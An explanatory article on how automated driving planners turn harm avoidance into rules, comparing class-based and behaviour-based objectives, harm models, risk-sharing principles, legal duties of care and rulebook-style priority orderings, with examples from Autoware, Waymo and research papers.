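# Harm avoidance in self-driving decision rules: treating road users by category or by behaviour

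## What a self-driving planner does with the goal of avoiding harm

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task without a human driver. Sensors measure the surroundings, software identifies what is there and predicts where it is heading, and the ADS's planner chooses the car's path and speed in response. Such systems already carry passengers on public roads. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, reports more than 200 million miles without a human driver in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

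Engineers cannot program the goal "do not hurt anyone" directly, because a computer needs conditions it can check against sensor data and an action for each. It also has to check them quickly. The rule engine that Bouchard, Sedwards and Czarnecki describe in *A Rule-Based Behaviour Planner for Autonomous Driving* (2024) made up to 300 decisions a second on city streets. Engineers can base a condition on what a road user is (a pedestrian, a cyclist, a school bus) or on what the sensors show that road user doing. Most systems use both, and the mix affects who is protected when part of the software makes a mistake.

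### From the kerb to the brakes

Suppose a woman steps off the kerb at a crosswalk about 40 metres, or roughly three seconds, ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical design, in which separate modules handle the car's response, each passing its output to the next.

Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) supply the raw data. A detector finds objects in the data and puts a box around each one, so the rest of the software receives the woman as a box with a size and a position. A tracker then links the boxes from successive moments and gives each object a unique ID, a step that *To New Beginnings* (2025), a survey of perception software, treats as standard. The linked boxes form her tracking history, a record of where she has been over the last few seconds. The software uses this history to work out her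 speed and direction, because a single box cannot show whether she is walking or waiting.

During these steps, usually along with the box, the software also assigns each object a class, such as vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". Lists of classes tend to be short. Waymo uses four for the lidar boxes in one of its research datasets (vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs), though it uses 28 for part of the camera images. The software has to assign a person on a skateboard, or one pushing a bicycle, to one of the classes on its list.

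The next step is trajectory prediction, a forecast of where the object will go. *MoDitector* (2025), a paper on testing these modules, defines the forecast as a series of future waypoints up to a fixed horizon, typically a few seconds away. The system may forecast two paths for the woman, one across the road and one back to the kerb, each with a probability.

The planner takes the forecasts and works in stages. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists three: path planning finds a way to the destination, behaviour planning then picks a manoeuvre, and motion planning turns that manoeuvre into an exact trajectory. Bouchard, Sedwards and Czarnecki work through a case much like the one at the kerb. Their car approaches an intersection at 35 km/h, where the limit is 50, while a pedestrian uses the crosswalk. Three behaviours fit the rules: drive at the speed limit, halt at the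 end of the lane, or halt at the stop line. The rule engine keeps the most conservative manoeuvre, halting, and a further set of rules selects the stop line as the place to halt. A local planner then draws a smooth trajectory to that point, and a controller converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands.

The whole chain then runs again on fresh data. This can correct an early mistake about the woman a fraction of a second later, although the car is closer to her by then.

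Some newer designs have fewer separate stages. In an end-to-end system, one neural network learns to turn sensor data into driving output. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said competitors increasingly rely on such systems, though a rival's remark is weak evidence of how they build their cars. Waymo's own design falls between these systems and more modular ones. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that fuses sensor data into objects and their meanings, a decoder that predicts other road users and generates trajectories, and a separate layer that checks those trajectories before the car follows them. This design still uses labelled objects, even though learned models do most of the processing.

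### Three jobs for one label

Once the woman has the label "pedestrian", that label can change the car's response through severity, prediction or duty.

Severity is how badly a collision would hurt a person. An impact that dents a car door can kill someone on foot, and class gives a quick estimate of how much protection a person has. Pedestrians and cyclists are called vulnerable road users because they have no protective shell. A harm model is a formula that estimates severity, and it can use class as an input alongside impact speed. Ordinary cars already use a simpler version of this idea. *Pedestrian Behavior Prediction* (2020) describes automatic emergency braking for pedestrians, which looks 1 to 2 seconds ahead and brakes if the driver cannot avoid a collision. The system brakes even if the crash is unavoidable, since a slower impact does less damage. With three seconds left, it would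 not yet have reacted to the woman, whereas an ADS has to deal with her while the situation is still ordinary.

Class also shapes the forecast. An older version of the forecasting module in Autoware, an open-source driving system, used very simple assumptions. As Autoware's *map_based_prediction* documents, it predicted that cars, buses and trucks would follow the road and that a person would go in a straight line everywhere except around a crosswalk. *Road User Specific Trajectory Prediction in Mixed Traffic Using Map Data* (Boekema, Moustafa and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons for treating the classes differently: vehicles mostly keep to their lanes and the legal direction, cyclists often ignore the direction of the lane, and pedestrians spend most of their time off the lanes. In the paper's recordings from the historical centre of Delft, most pedestrians walked along the road or stood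 still rather than crossing it. A forecast from class alone would therefore give a rather low probability of the woman stepping out. In 2021 guidelines reported by Autonomous Vehicle International, the company Argo AI and the League of American Bicyclists similarly recommended a separate class for cyclists, because they behave unlike pedestrians or scooter users.

Duty is what the traffic code requires of a driver towards someone. Codes assign many duties by category. Drivers yield to people on crosswalks and stop for a school bus that is letting children off, and one recall of Waymo's software involved the school bus duty. An ADS needs the class to pick the right duty, and after that, movement may hardly matter. In Autoware's tutorial *Driving through a crosswalk*, the car stops once for a pedestrian anywhere on a crosswalk without traffic lights, whether walking or standing still. After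 a few seconds the car checks whether anyone is on its planned path and, if nobody is, drives on.

These jobs are much easier to separate in an explanation than in a finished system. Waymo's *Advocacy Meets Innovation* gives three feet as the minimum space the company's cars are meant to leave when passing a cyclist. A cyclist has no protective shell, may swerve around a pothole, and has a legal right to that gap in many US states. Any of these reasons would justify the number, so we can't tell from the number alone which one the engineers had in mind. The reason matters when somebody wants to change the gap, because a gap required by law stays at three feet even at walking pace, while one meant to prevent injury should probably grow with the car's speed.

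### What the car can learn by watching

A woman about to cross the road and a woman waiting for a friend are both labelled "pedestrian", but they move differently. Measured speed and heading are the simplest form of observed behaviour, and the same Autoware forecasting module uses them. It adds a path across the road for a person who moves towards a crosswalk or stops near one. For a vehicle, it uses sideways speed and the change in distance to the lane boundary. Its default settings are meant to detect a lane change one second before the vehicle crosses the line.

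Signals and gestures carry meaning by convention. Indicators and brake lights show what a driver is about to do, and a raised hand can mean "stop" or "go ahead". Waymo gives the example of a police officer directing traffic by hand at the scene of a collision. The company interprets such scenes with a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together. It considers this model too slow for real-time control, so the model supplies hints to a faster system that drives the car. A road user's class still matters here, because an officer's wave, unlike a bystander's, changes what the car is allowed to do.

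Breaking a traffic rule is also evidence of how a road user may behave. When a driver goes the wrong way down a street, any forecast that assumed legal driving is useless. Autoware's older module responds by ignoring the lane and projecting the vehicle's motion in a straight line. The final output of the prediction model that Boekema and colleagues started from can also depart from the lanes, which helps with a car that reverses along a one-way street. Planners also have to allow for pedestrians, who break rules more casually. Autoware's crosswalk software, for instance, monitors an area around the painted crossing as well as the crossing itself.

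### Category-based and behaviour-based objectives

A planner adds penalties, called costs, to each candidate trajectory and selects the trajectory with the lowest total. A category-based objective is a rule or cost whose trigger, weight or assumptions depend on an object's class. A behaviour-based objective is a rule or cost that depends on what the sensors observe an object doing, whatever its class.

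The terms describe design choices rather than two established schools. Whole systems are hard to sort under them because a single rule often contains both.

Autoware's yield rule tests an object's class first and its motion second. Autoware's *Crosswalk* documents separate switches for pedestrians, bicycles, motorcycles and unknown objects, and the rule ignores every object in a class whose switch is off. For other objects, the module checks whether the predicted path enters the area around the crosswalk, then compares when the object and the car would reach the point where their paths meet. With the settings in the documentation's example, the car continues without stopping only if it would get there more than four seconds before the object or more than 13 seconds after. If a woman at the kerb needs about two seconds to reach that point and the car needs three, the module plans a stop. It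 would also plan a stop for a cyclist with the same timing, provided the bicycle switch is on.

A rule can depend on a road user's class without mentioning it. In the worked example from Bouchard and colleagues, the vehicle halts when something obstructs the crosswalk. Whether class affects that decision depends on what the perception software counts as an obstruction. Waymo's checking layer tests each proposed trajectory against physical limits, which apply to a pedestrian and a fallen ladder alike, and against traffic laws, many of which can be applied only after the road user has been classified.

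### The gap between a rule and its purpose

The rule "yield to pedestrians" stands in for the goal of getting pedestrians across the road unhurt, because a computer can check the rule. Autoware's developers say their crosswalk module exists to provide "safe passage for crosswalk users", but the module can act only on a category label, a forecast of movement, a pair of arrival times and the colour of a traffic light. Following the rule serves the purpose as long as these match the facts. The same is true of every rule in a planner, including those based on behaviour, since a measured speed is also only a clue to what somebody will do next.

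The most obvious way for a category-based rule to fail to prevent harm is for perception to assign the wrong label. "Yield to pedestrians" protects a pedestrian only if perception labels her as one. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle. Its software had tracked her for 5.6 seconds without ever classifying her correctly, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. A missing label can have a similar effect. One of Autoware's learned predictors publishes forecasts only for objects whose class is on a configured list, so the planner gets no forecast from that module for any other object. Autoware lists this among its known limits. Planners often have little defence against such errors. In *Control Analysis and Design for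 Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe that research on driving policies usually assumes ideal perception, although real perception systems miss objects and misclassify them.

Wrong labels can also make a car stop when no pedestrian is there. Autoware's crosswalk documentation warns that perception may mistake a tree or a pole for a pedestrian, and that the car may then stop suddenly. Autoware offers an option to ignore stationary objects that newly appear around a crosswalk with traffic lights. This would prevent those false alarms, but when deciding whether to yield, the car would also ignore a real person who comes into view from behind a van and pauses at the kerb.

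The software can correctly identify a pedestrian and measure her speed as zero, yet wrongly predict what she will do in the next two seconds. If someone stands near a crosswalk without crossing, a car that always yields may wait forever, so the module cancels the yield after a set time. This is sensible, and human drivers do it too, but it assumes that a person who has stood still for long enough does not intend to walk. Someone who is slow, or nervous of the car, may set off just as the time runs out.

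Finally, the rules may be in the wrong order. Autoware's module does not yield to pedestrians while their light is red, and where the camera does not detect the pedestrian light, Autoware estimates its colour from the lights for vehicles. So this rule does not protect a woman who crosses against the light, and some other part of the software has to brake for her. The same module has an optional setting that cancels a planned stop if stopping in time would take harder braking than a set limit. Emergency braking systems, by contrast, brake anyway to make the impact slower. Ranking manoeuvres by how conservative they are, as Bouchard and colleagues do, can also fail, because a sudden halt with a lorry close behind can injure the people in the car. Better cameras would not fix these problems, because the software can identify the woman's class and path correctly and still apply the wrong rule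 first.

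## Deciding whose harm counts and how much

A sudden halt can save a pedestrian and injure the people in the car, so a planner needs to compare harm to one person with harm to another. Most research on the problem compares risks, where the risk to a person is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose one trajectory past the crosswalk has a 2% chance of hitting the woman hard, with a harm of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and another has a 4% chance of hitting her at a lower speed, with a harm of 0.2. The risks are 0.010 and 0.008, so the second trajectory is slightly better for her, although it is twice as likely to hit her.

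Adding these products for everybody nearby gives one figure for a whole trajectory, but that figure doesn't show who bears the risk. A car that moves over to give a cyclist more room gets closer to oncoming traffic. Small transfers of risk like this happen on every ordinary drive and are far more common than crashes in which the car must hit one person or another.

### From candidate trajectories to risks

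In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) describe a planner that calculates these transfers explicitly. It first generates many candidate trajectories from the car's current state. A neural network predicts each road user's most likely path, with a bell-shaped spread of other possible positions around it. The planner then compares that spread with the car's planned positions to calculate a collision probability for every moment of every trajectory.

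For each person, the planner multiplies each collision probability along the trajectory by the estimated harm and takes the highest product as the risk. It does not add the products because the chance of hitting someone now and the chance of hitting her a moment later largely describe the same crash.

The planner then sorts the trajectories into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, above a maximum acceptable risk, and valid. It considers only trajectories from the best available level. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the maximum risk and staying behind would not, the car stays behind. Among valid trajectories, the planner picks the one with the best combined score for risk, comfort and progress. When no valid trajectory exists, it chooses by risk alone.

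Geisslinger and colleagues give no figure for the maximum. They point out that speed limits already trade safety against traffic flow without anyone stating how much of one is given up for the other, and they want society to set the maximum.

### Speed change, mass and protection

A harm model has to work within a fraction of a second and from things a car can measure or guess. The one in this planner starts from how abruptly a collision changes a person's speed. It first works out how fast two road users, A and B, are moving relative to each other, and then gives A a share of that speed:

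$$v_{\text{rel}} = \sqrt{v_B^2 - 2v_Bv_A\cos\alpha + v_A^2}, \qquad \Delta v_A = v_{\text{rel}}\cdot\frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}$$

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed, α is the angle between the two directions of travel and Δ*v*<sub>A</sub> is the change in A's speed. The fraction is A's share of the relative speed, and the lighter party gets the larger share. If A is standing still, the relative speed is simply B's speed.

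Here is what the formula gives when an 1,800 kg car hits something stationary at 10 m/s (36 km/h):

| Struck by the car | Its change in speed | The car's change in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, 75 kg | 9.6 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| Motorcycle and rider, 280 kg | 8.7 m/s | 1.3 m/s |
| Car, 1,500 kg | 5.5 m/s | 4.5 m/s |
| Bus, 12,000 kg | 1.3 m/s | 8.7 m/s |

The word "vulnerable" refers largely to a difference in mass. When a car hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian takes nearly all of the speed change and the people in the car hardly notice it. Much of the rest is a difference in protection. In these examples, the motorcyclist and the driver who runs into the bus both change speed by 8.7 m/s, but the driver has a seat belt, an airbag and a bonnet that crumples.

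To turn speed change into harm, the planner uses an S-shaped curve:

$$H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c_0 - c_1\Delta v - c_{\text{area}}}}$$

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to US crash records. *c*<sub>area</sub> represents the part of the vehicle that took the impact, and *H* is the probability of at least one serious injury, defined as level 3 or higher on a medical scale that runs to 6. They use one curve for protected road users, such as people in cars and lorries, and another for unprotected ones, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

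The class label therefore selects the curve and probably also supplies the mass, since a camera cannot measure mass. Speed and angle come from observation. If the software mistook a van for a car, it would get the mass somewhat wrong, but mistaking a cyclist for a car would give it the wrong curve as well as the wrong mass.

Even with correct labels, the estimate of harm is rough. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, note that injuries also depend on how the occupants are sitting and how strong their particular vehicle is, and another car can't see either. For a pedestrian, the height of the bonnet's front edge affects which part of the body the car strikes.

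### Dividing the risk

Once every person has a risk figure, the planner needs a rule for choosing between distributions. Geisslinger and colleagues combine four principles in one cost:

$$J_{\text{Risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

The weights *w* set how much each principle counts. *J*<sub>B</sub> is the average risk per road user, which a utilitarian would want to minimise. *J*<sub>E</sub> is the average difference in risk between pairs of people, so it penalises inequality. *J*<sub>M</sub> is the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, and follows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of giving priority to the worst-off. *J*<sub>R</sub> gives less weight to people responsible for the danger.

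These principles can disagree even in a simple case, such as a car with one passenger that has three ways to pass a cyclist. The first gives the cyclist 8 units of risk and the passenger none, the second gives them 5 and 4, and the third gives both of them 8. The first option has the lowest average risk (4, against 4.5 and 8). If inequality, measured as the difference between the two risks, is added with equal weight, the totals are 12, 5.5 and 8. The second option is then best, which seems reasonable. But the third also scores better than the first, although it makes the passenger worse off and does nothing for the cyclist. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection to equality. If the second option were unavailable, the planner would choose the third unless other terms in the cost function prevented it.

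A different formula avoids the problem in this case. *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles* (De Moura, Chatila and colleagues, 2020) proposes a Rawlsian rule for unavoidable collisions. The rule starts with the most equal option, then reduces the largest expected harm, provided nobody ends up worse off than at the start. Applied to the same three options, it starts at 8 and 8 and moves to 5 and 4. *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) makes a similar philosophical critique of the Munich planner. According to a later engineering paper's summary, it objects that the planner takes some principles out of context and that these principles directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

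The responsibility term brings in behaviour. For each road user, the planner calculates a reachable set, meaning all the positions that person could physically and legally reach within a given time. If a possible collision lies outside the set because getting there would break a traffic rule, the planner assigns that person a share of responsibility between 0 and 1 and discounts the risk accordingly. The share never reaches 1, because the planner would then ignore the person in the average altogether. The responsibility principle is the most behaviour-based of the four, but it still depends partly on category. Motorised road users also get a small share whatever they do, because their mass brings danger into traffic.

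Geisslinger and colleagues intend the discount never to make endangering a rule-breaker attractive in itself, but the formulas as printed do not guarantee this. *J*<sub>B</sub> divides by the number of road users and *J*<sub>R</sub> does not, so with ten people in the scene, a rule-breaker's responsibility share of 0.3 outweighs their one-tenth share of the average. Dividing both terms by the same number would fix this.

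The researchers tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and some built by hand to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks in each group, the ethical planner kept the car's occupants about as safe as the selfish planner did and considerably reduced the risk to others, especially vulnerable road users. Vulnerable road users still faced more risk than anyone else, because a crash hurts them more.

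The simulated crashes support this less clearly. Total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, and the group says it had few accidents to judge from. The simulated traffic did not react to the car, so the group left the responsibility principle out of the evaluation. It gave all the principles it tested equal weight, and nobody has argued that this is the right setting.

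### Risk from the other driver's seat

All of these figures come from the car's own sensors and forecasts. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, argue that this leaves out the risk from other road users' perspectives. A self-driving car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in front may know exactly how much room there is, but the manoeuvre is much riskier from the perspective of the other driver, who has not seen it coming.

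Their planner can minimise risk from three perspectives: the car's own (egoistic), that of the other road users (altruistic), or the average of the two (collective). Because the car cannot know what others expect it to do, it assumes they expect roughly what it is planning, with uncertainty that the researchers set by hand to low, moderate or high. They ran each of 683 scenarios, which involved T-junctions, merging and a US highway, seven times, once with the egoistic setting and three times with each of the other two.

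Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered that of every other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic setting gave the highest total risk cost because it put so much risk on the car. At the T-junctions, the car covered up to 11% less distance with the altruistic setting than with the egoistic one, and about 1% less with the collective one. In one merging scenario with the collective setting, the car accelerated into a narrow gap when the planner assumed that other drivers could predict the car's movements well, and dropped back to a larger gap when it assumed they could not.

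The percentages measure the same calculated cost that the planner was minimising, so they do not show that fewer people would get hurt. The other vehicles did not react to the car in this study either, and cutting in is dangerous largely because of how surprised drivers react. The study does show that a planner can account for another person's uncertainty with only a modest sacrifice. Tolksdorf and colleagues also say that the Munich planner treats the severity of a crash as the same for both sides. This seems inconsistent with its harm model, which calculates a separate speed change for each party. Their criticism applies better to uncertainty, which the Munich planner does calculate from the car's side alone.

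### Vulnerability, age and moral claims

In 2020, the European Commission's expert group on automated vehicles supported giving pedestrians more protection than they would get from adding up everyone's likely injuries. According to Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, the group recommended that cars adapt their behaviour to correct existing inequalities of risk, and that no category of road user face more harm than before, even if total harm falls. Koopman and Widen quote researcher Noah Goodall's example of a self-driving car that killed 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians, which would save 900 lives overall but might still be unacceptable.

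One objection to the extra weight is that it counts the same fragility twice, since the harm model already includes it. Another is that manufacturers may have a reason to build cars that protect their passengers at all costs. Geisslinger and colleagues cite a survey-based study suggesting that passengers have a personal incentive to choose such cars. Supporters reply that the extra weight reflects who creates the danger. Pedestrians bring little mass or speed into traffic, and without motor vehicles hardly anyone would die on the roads. This is a good reply, but it supports weighting people by the mass and speed they bring rather than by class. Someone riding a heavy cargo bike fast would then deserve less extra protection than someone walking.

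Finer distinctions between road users quickly cause problems. In Goodall's best-known case, a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Minimising harm means hitting the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive, but this gives riders a reason not to wear one. Hitting the rider without a helmet looks like a punishment for breaking the law.

In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving prohibited "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)" in an unavoidable crash. The public is more willing to make such distinctions. The Moral Machine, an online survey, collected almost 40 million decisions about whom a driverless car should spare, and according to Scimex's *Expert Reaction* the shared preferences included saving more lives and saving the young. The US answers also favoured letting elderly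 people, obese people and people with criminal records die rather than others, which is a fair reason not to base ethical rules on a survey.

Age is a hard case for the ban because it affects how badly a person is injured as well as how much their life is supposedly worth. An 80-year-old is more likely than a 30-year-old to die from the same impact. Geisslinger and colleagues leave age out of their harm model to comply with rules like the German one, so the model will tend to underestimate the harm a collision does to an old pedestrian. A car that slowed down more for frail people in general would not be trading one life against another, and the commission's reasons arguably do not apply to it.

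Evans and colleagues' Ethical Valence Theory separates the two roles of age. Everyone near the car has a claim to safety, which is stronger the worse their injury would be. Each person also has a valence, a rank that reflects how much society wants to protect people like them. A moral profile determines how the car weighs passengers against everyone else. Under "risk-averse altruism", the car protects the highest-ranked person unless the passengers face severe injury. Under "threshold egoism", it protects the passengers unless someone of higher rank faces severe injury.

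In the worked example, a car can hit an oncoming vehicle, a young pedestrian or a wall, and the pedestrian has the highest rank. At 7.5 m/s the altruistic profile steers the car into the wall and the egoistic one steers it into the pedestrian. At 15 m/s the egoistic car hits the wall and the altruistic car runs over the pedestrian, which few people who picked a setting called altruism would expect. Every option counts as severe at that speed, so the altruistic car falls back on protecting its passengers by hitting the pedestrian, whose body would barely slow the car.

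Evans and colleagues offer a framework for testing which rankings and profiles people will accept, but do not claim to have found the right ranking. They concede that under the German ban little would remain except types of road user, such as cyclist and pedestrian. Their theory applies only once a harmful collision is unavoidable, so the ordinary planner still handles everyday transfers of risk.

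### The duty-of-care argument

*Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) argues that a car should not compare victims. On this view, driving is a social contract. The law gives each road user a duty of care towards the others, and a car that meets its duty to every person has done what ethics requires. The car may not break its duty to one person to rescue another, even if doing so would reduce the total harm.

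They express this as a duty-of-care envelope around the car, the minimum acceptable gap between it and any other road user. The gap can vary with speed, road surface and whether the other party is a vulnerable road user. Anyone who enters the envelope, or is about to, becomes the "imminent hazard". Suppose a pedestrian suddenly enters a two-lane road and braking alone will not prevent a collision. If the oncoming lane is empty, the car may cross the double yellow line to avoid her. If another vehicle is coming and the swerve would intrude on that vehicle's envelope, the car has to keep it out of the conflict by staying in its lane and braking as hard as it can, even though it will hit the pedestrian.

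The drawback is that this rule ignores severity. D'Amato and colleagues count any collision as harm, however bad, and entering the oncoming driver's envelope is enough to rule out the swerve. A pedestrian could be hit at the full 9.6 m/s from the table to spare a well-protected driver a near miss. They defend the rule partly on practical grounds, since nobody can reliably predict the outcome of a crash several seconds ahead, and partly on the basis of rights. Here they follow the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who concluded that it is wrong to save more people by violating someone's rights. The practical argument is weaker in the near-miss case, where the likely injuries differ so much that even a crude harm model would get the comparison right.

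The rule does not very closely follow the principle, which might seem fair, that whoever causes a danger should bear it. Under the rule's own definition, an imminent hazard can also arise from the car's failure to keep its distance. The rule would treat a woman who is crossing lawfully, but whom the software detects too late, the same as one who ran out between parked cars. It is better understood as a protection for bystanders than as a judgement on the pedestrian. Her fault would be difficult to judge anyway because, as the philosopher Antti Kauppinen has observed, some people run into the street out of carelessness and others because someone is chasing them, and a planner that discounts the risk to rule-breakers usually cannot distinguish between them.

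### The legal standard of driving

US law, as D'Amato and colleagues describe it, already contains much of this view. The Uniform Vehicle Code, a model for state traffic laws, requires drivers to take due care to avoid any pedestrian regardless of its other provisions, so drivers owe that care even to someone crossing against the light. The defence of necessity can excuse breaking a traffic rule to prevent a greater and imminent harm when no lawful option would work. In *Leming v. Texas*, the state's highest criminal court accepted that a driver may leave the lane to some degree to avoid a cyclist who has strayed out of a bike lane. D'Amato and colleagues conclude that self-driving cars don't need new laws, but do need engineers who can turn words like "reasonable" into distances.

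Germany and Britain have passed new laws. Germany's 2021 amendment to its Road Traffic Act requires an autonomous car to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If danger to someone's life is unavoidable, the system may not weigh lives by personal characteristics, much as the ethics commission had asked. Engineers may still use road users' mass, speed and protection in ordinary planning.

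Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and improving road safety overall. This standard is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Two years earlier, the Law Commission, whose review informed the Act, also recommended against shifting risk onto vulnerable groups. A United Nations framework document quoted by Geisslinger and colleagues states only that automated vehicles must not cause "any non-tolerable risk", without specifying who must tolerate which risks.

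Self-driving cars could reduce road deaths and still drive carelessly. Koopman and Widen imagine cars that cut pedestrian deaths by 90%, with every remaining death caused by a car rolling through a stop sign. Each of those deaths would still involve negligent driving. Koopman and Widen want regulators to require both fewer deaths and careful driving. For a planner, this means that a low sum of risks cannot excuse a manoeuvre that no careful driver would make.

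### Animals

The German commission placed human life above animals and property. Harm models for people go further and leave animals out, so hitting an animal counts as zero harm unless it also endangers a person. D'Amato and colleagues mention animals as natural hazards, alongside falling objects.

On 27 October 2025, a Waymo car in San Francisco ran over KitKat, a nine-year-old cat who lived in a corner shop. The car had stopped at the kerb to pick up passengers. According to Waymo's report to the US road safety regulator, the cat sat down partly under the front right corner of the car, and a pedestrian crouched and seemed to reach for it. The cat moved further underneath. The pedestrian stepped back, the car pulled away and its right rear tyre hit the cat. KitKat died that night, and neighbours built an altar outside the shop.

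Putting people first does not settle a case like this, because no person's safety was at stake. The car was stationary, and waiting would have delayed its passengers by a few seconds. The person crouching at the front corner was also a sign that something might be under the car, regardless of how the software classified the cat or whether it detected the cat at all.

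## Ranking the rules and handling conflicts between them

Waiting a few more seconds for a cat to move would not have broken any other rule, but a car can often follow one rule only by breaking another. It may have to cross a solid line to give a cyclist enough room, or hold up traffic while it waits for a stopped bus. Engineers have to decide in advance how the planner will settle these conflicts. How they write that decision can change what the car does, even when everyone agrees which rule matters more.

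### Hard limits, weighted sums and ranked lists

A hard limit removes every trajectory that breaks it. If "never enter a closed lane" is a hard limit, the planner discards any path into that lane, however short or smooth. Such rules are easy to explain and check, but they fail when every available trajectory breaks at least one of them, because the planner has nothing to choose from. In that case, Geisslinger and colleagues' planner falls back on the least bad group of trajectories.

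A weighted sum always produces an answer. The planner scores each trajectory on every rule, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

$$J(x) = w_1 r_1(x) + w_2 r_2(x) + \dots + w_n r_n(x)$$

Here *r*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) is how badly trajectory *x* breaks rule *i*, and *w*<sub>i</sub> is how much that rule matters. The weakness is that enough small penalties for delay will eventually outweigh a large penalty for danger, and engineers can't easily foresee every situation where this will happen.

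With a ranked list, the planner compares trajectories on the most important rule and uses the next rule only to break a tie. It therefore never breaks a higher-ranked rule just to avoid a delay, however long.

### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, by Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, describes a more flexible form of ranking, which nuTonomy used on its self-driving cars. A rulebook is a set of driving rules with a stated order of priority. Each rule scores a complete outcome, including the movements of everyone else on the road. Zero means full compliance, and a higher score means a worse violation.

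The scores matter because a car sometimes has to break a rule. Suppose the speed limit is 45 km/h and the rule gives a penalty of 1 to any drive that exceeds it. Once a car has had to exceed the limit, staying above it adds no further penalty, so the rule does nothing to make the car slow down. Censi and colleagues suggest counting the time spent above the limit instead, and perhaps multiplying it by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest using the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, which is a very simple harm model. The rules don't exclude any outcome outright, so the planner can pick the least terrible option when every option is terrible.

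To compare two outcomes, *x* and *y*, the planner looks at each rule that *x* breaks more badly than *y*. Outcome *x* is at least as good as *y* if, for each of those rules, there is a higher-priority rule that *x* breaks less badly:

$$x \lesssim y \iff \text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ some } r' > r \text{ has } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

For example, a car comes upon an obstacle too late to stop. It can either hit the obstacle or swerve across a double solid line into an empty lane. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so the car swerves.

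The priority order can be partial, meaning that some pairs of rules are unranked. If nobody has ranked obstacle clearance against lane keeping, squeezing past an obstacle inside the lane is neither better nor worse than leaving the lane to give it more room. Censi and colleagues leave these gaps on purpose. They would like regulators to set the important priorities after a public debate and developers to fill in the rest. A new rule can safely go at the bottom of the order, but anywhere else it may reverse comparisons that the old rulebook had settled.

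Weighted sums and ranked lists are both special cases of a rulebook. Engineers can merge rules of equal rank into one weighted sum, and a rulebook with every rule on a separate level is an ordinary ranked list.

One of nuTonomy's experiments shows that the ranking of rules can change which vehicle a car hits. The team made two simulated vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead of the car, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed almost 13 metres to stop. With a single rule against collisions, the planner swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because the longer path gave the car more room to slow down. When the team ranked avoiding at-fault collisions above avoiding other collisions, the car stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle. This second ranking, which is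 close to D'Amato and colleagues' duty-of-care argument, led to the harder crash.

### Ranking risks instead of outcomes

The original rulebook compares complete outcomes, but a planner has to choose before it knows what the pedestrian will do. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, adapts the method to this problem. Each rule gets a risk measure ρ and a threshold γ:

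$$r_{\text{risk}}(\tau) = \max\{\rho(r_\tau) - \gamma,\ 0\}$$

The car's trajectory is τ, and *r*<sub>τ</sub> is its violation score, which varies with what other people do. The risk measure turns the possible scores into one number, which can be their average, the worst case, or a percentile such as the 99.9th. Any risk up to the threshold counts as zero, so once a trajectory is good enough on a high-priority rule, the planner can consider lower-priority rules.

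In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a group of pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. The probabilities are illustrative. There is a 98% chance that nobody will enter the road and a 0.1% chance that somebody will stumble or walk into it whatever the car does. There is a 0.9% chance that somebody will cross if the car slows down at all, because they take this as an invitation, and a 1% chance that somebody will cross only if the car brakes harder than 3 m/s². The collision score is the square of the impact speed.

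| What the car does | Chance that someone enters the road | Speed at impact | Average collision score | Scores on other rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed and position | 0.1% | 15 m/s | 0.225 | None |
| Slows gently, at 1 m/s² | 1% | 13.2 m/s | 1.75 | Traffic flow 1.77 |
| Brakes to a stop, at 4.5 m/s² | 2% | No impact | 0 | Traffic flow 15, comfort 12.25 |
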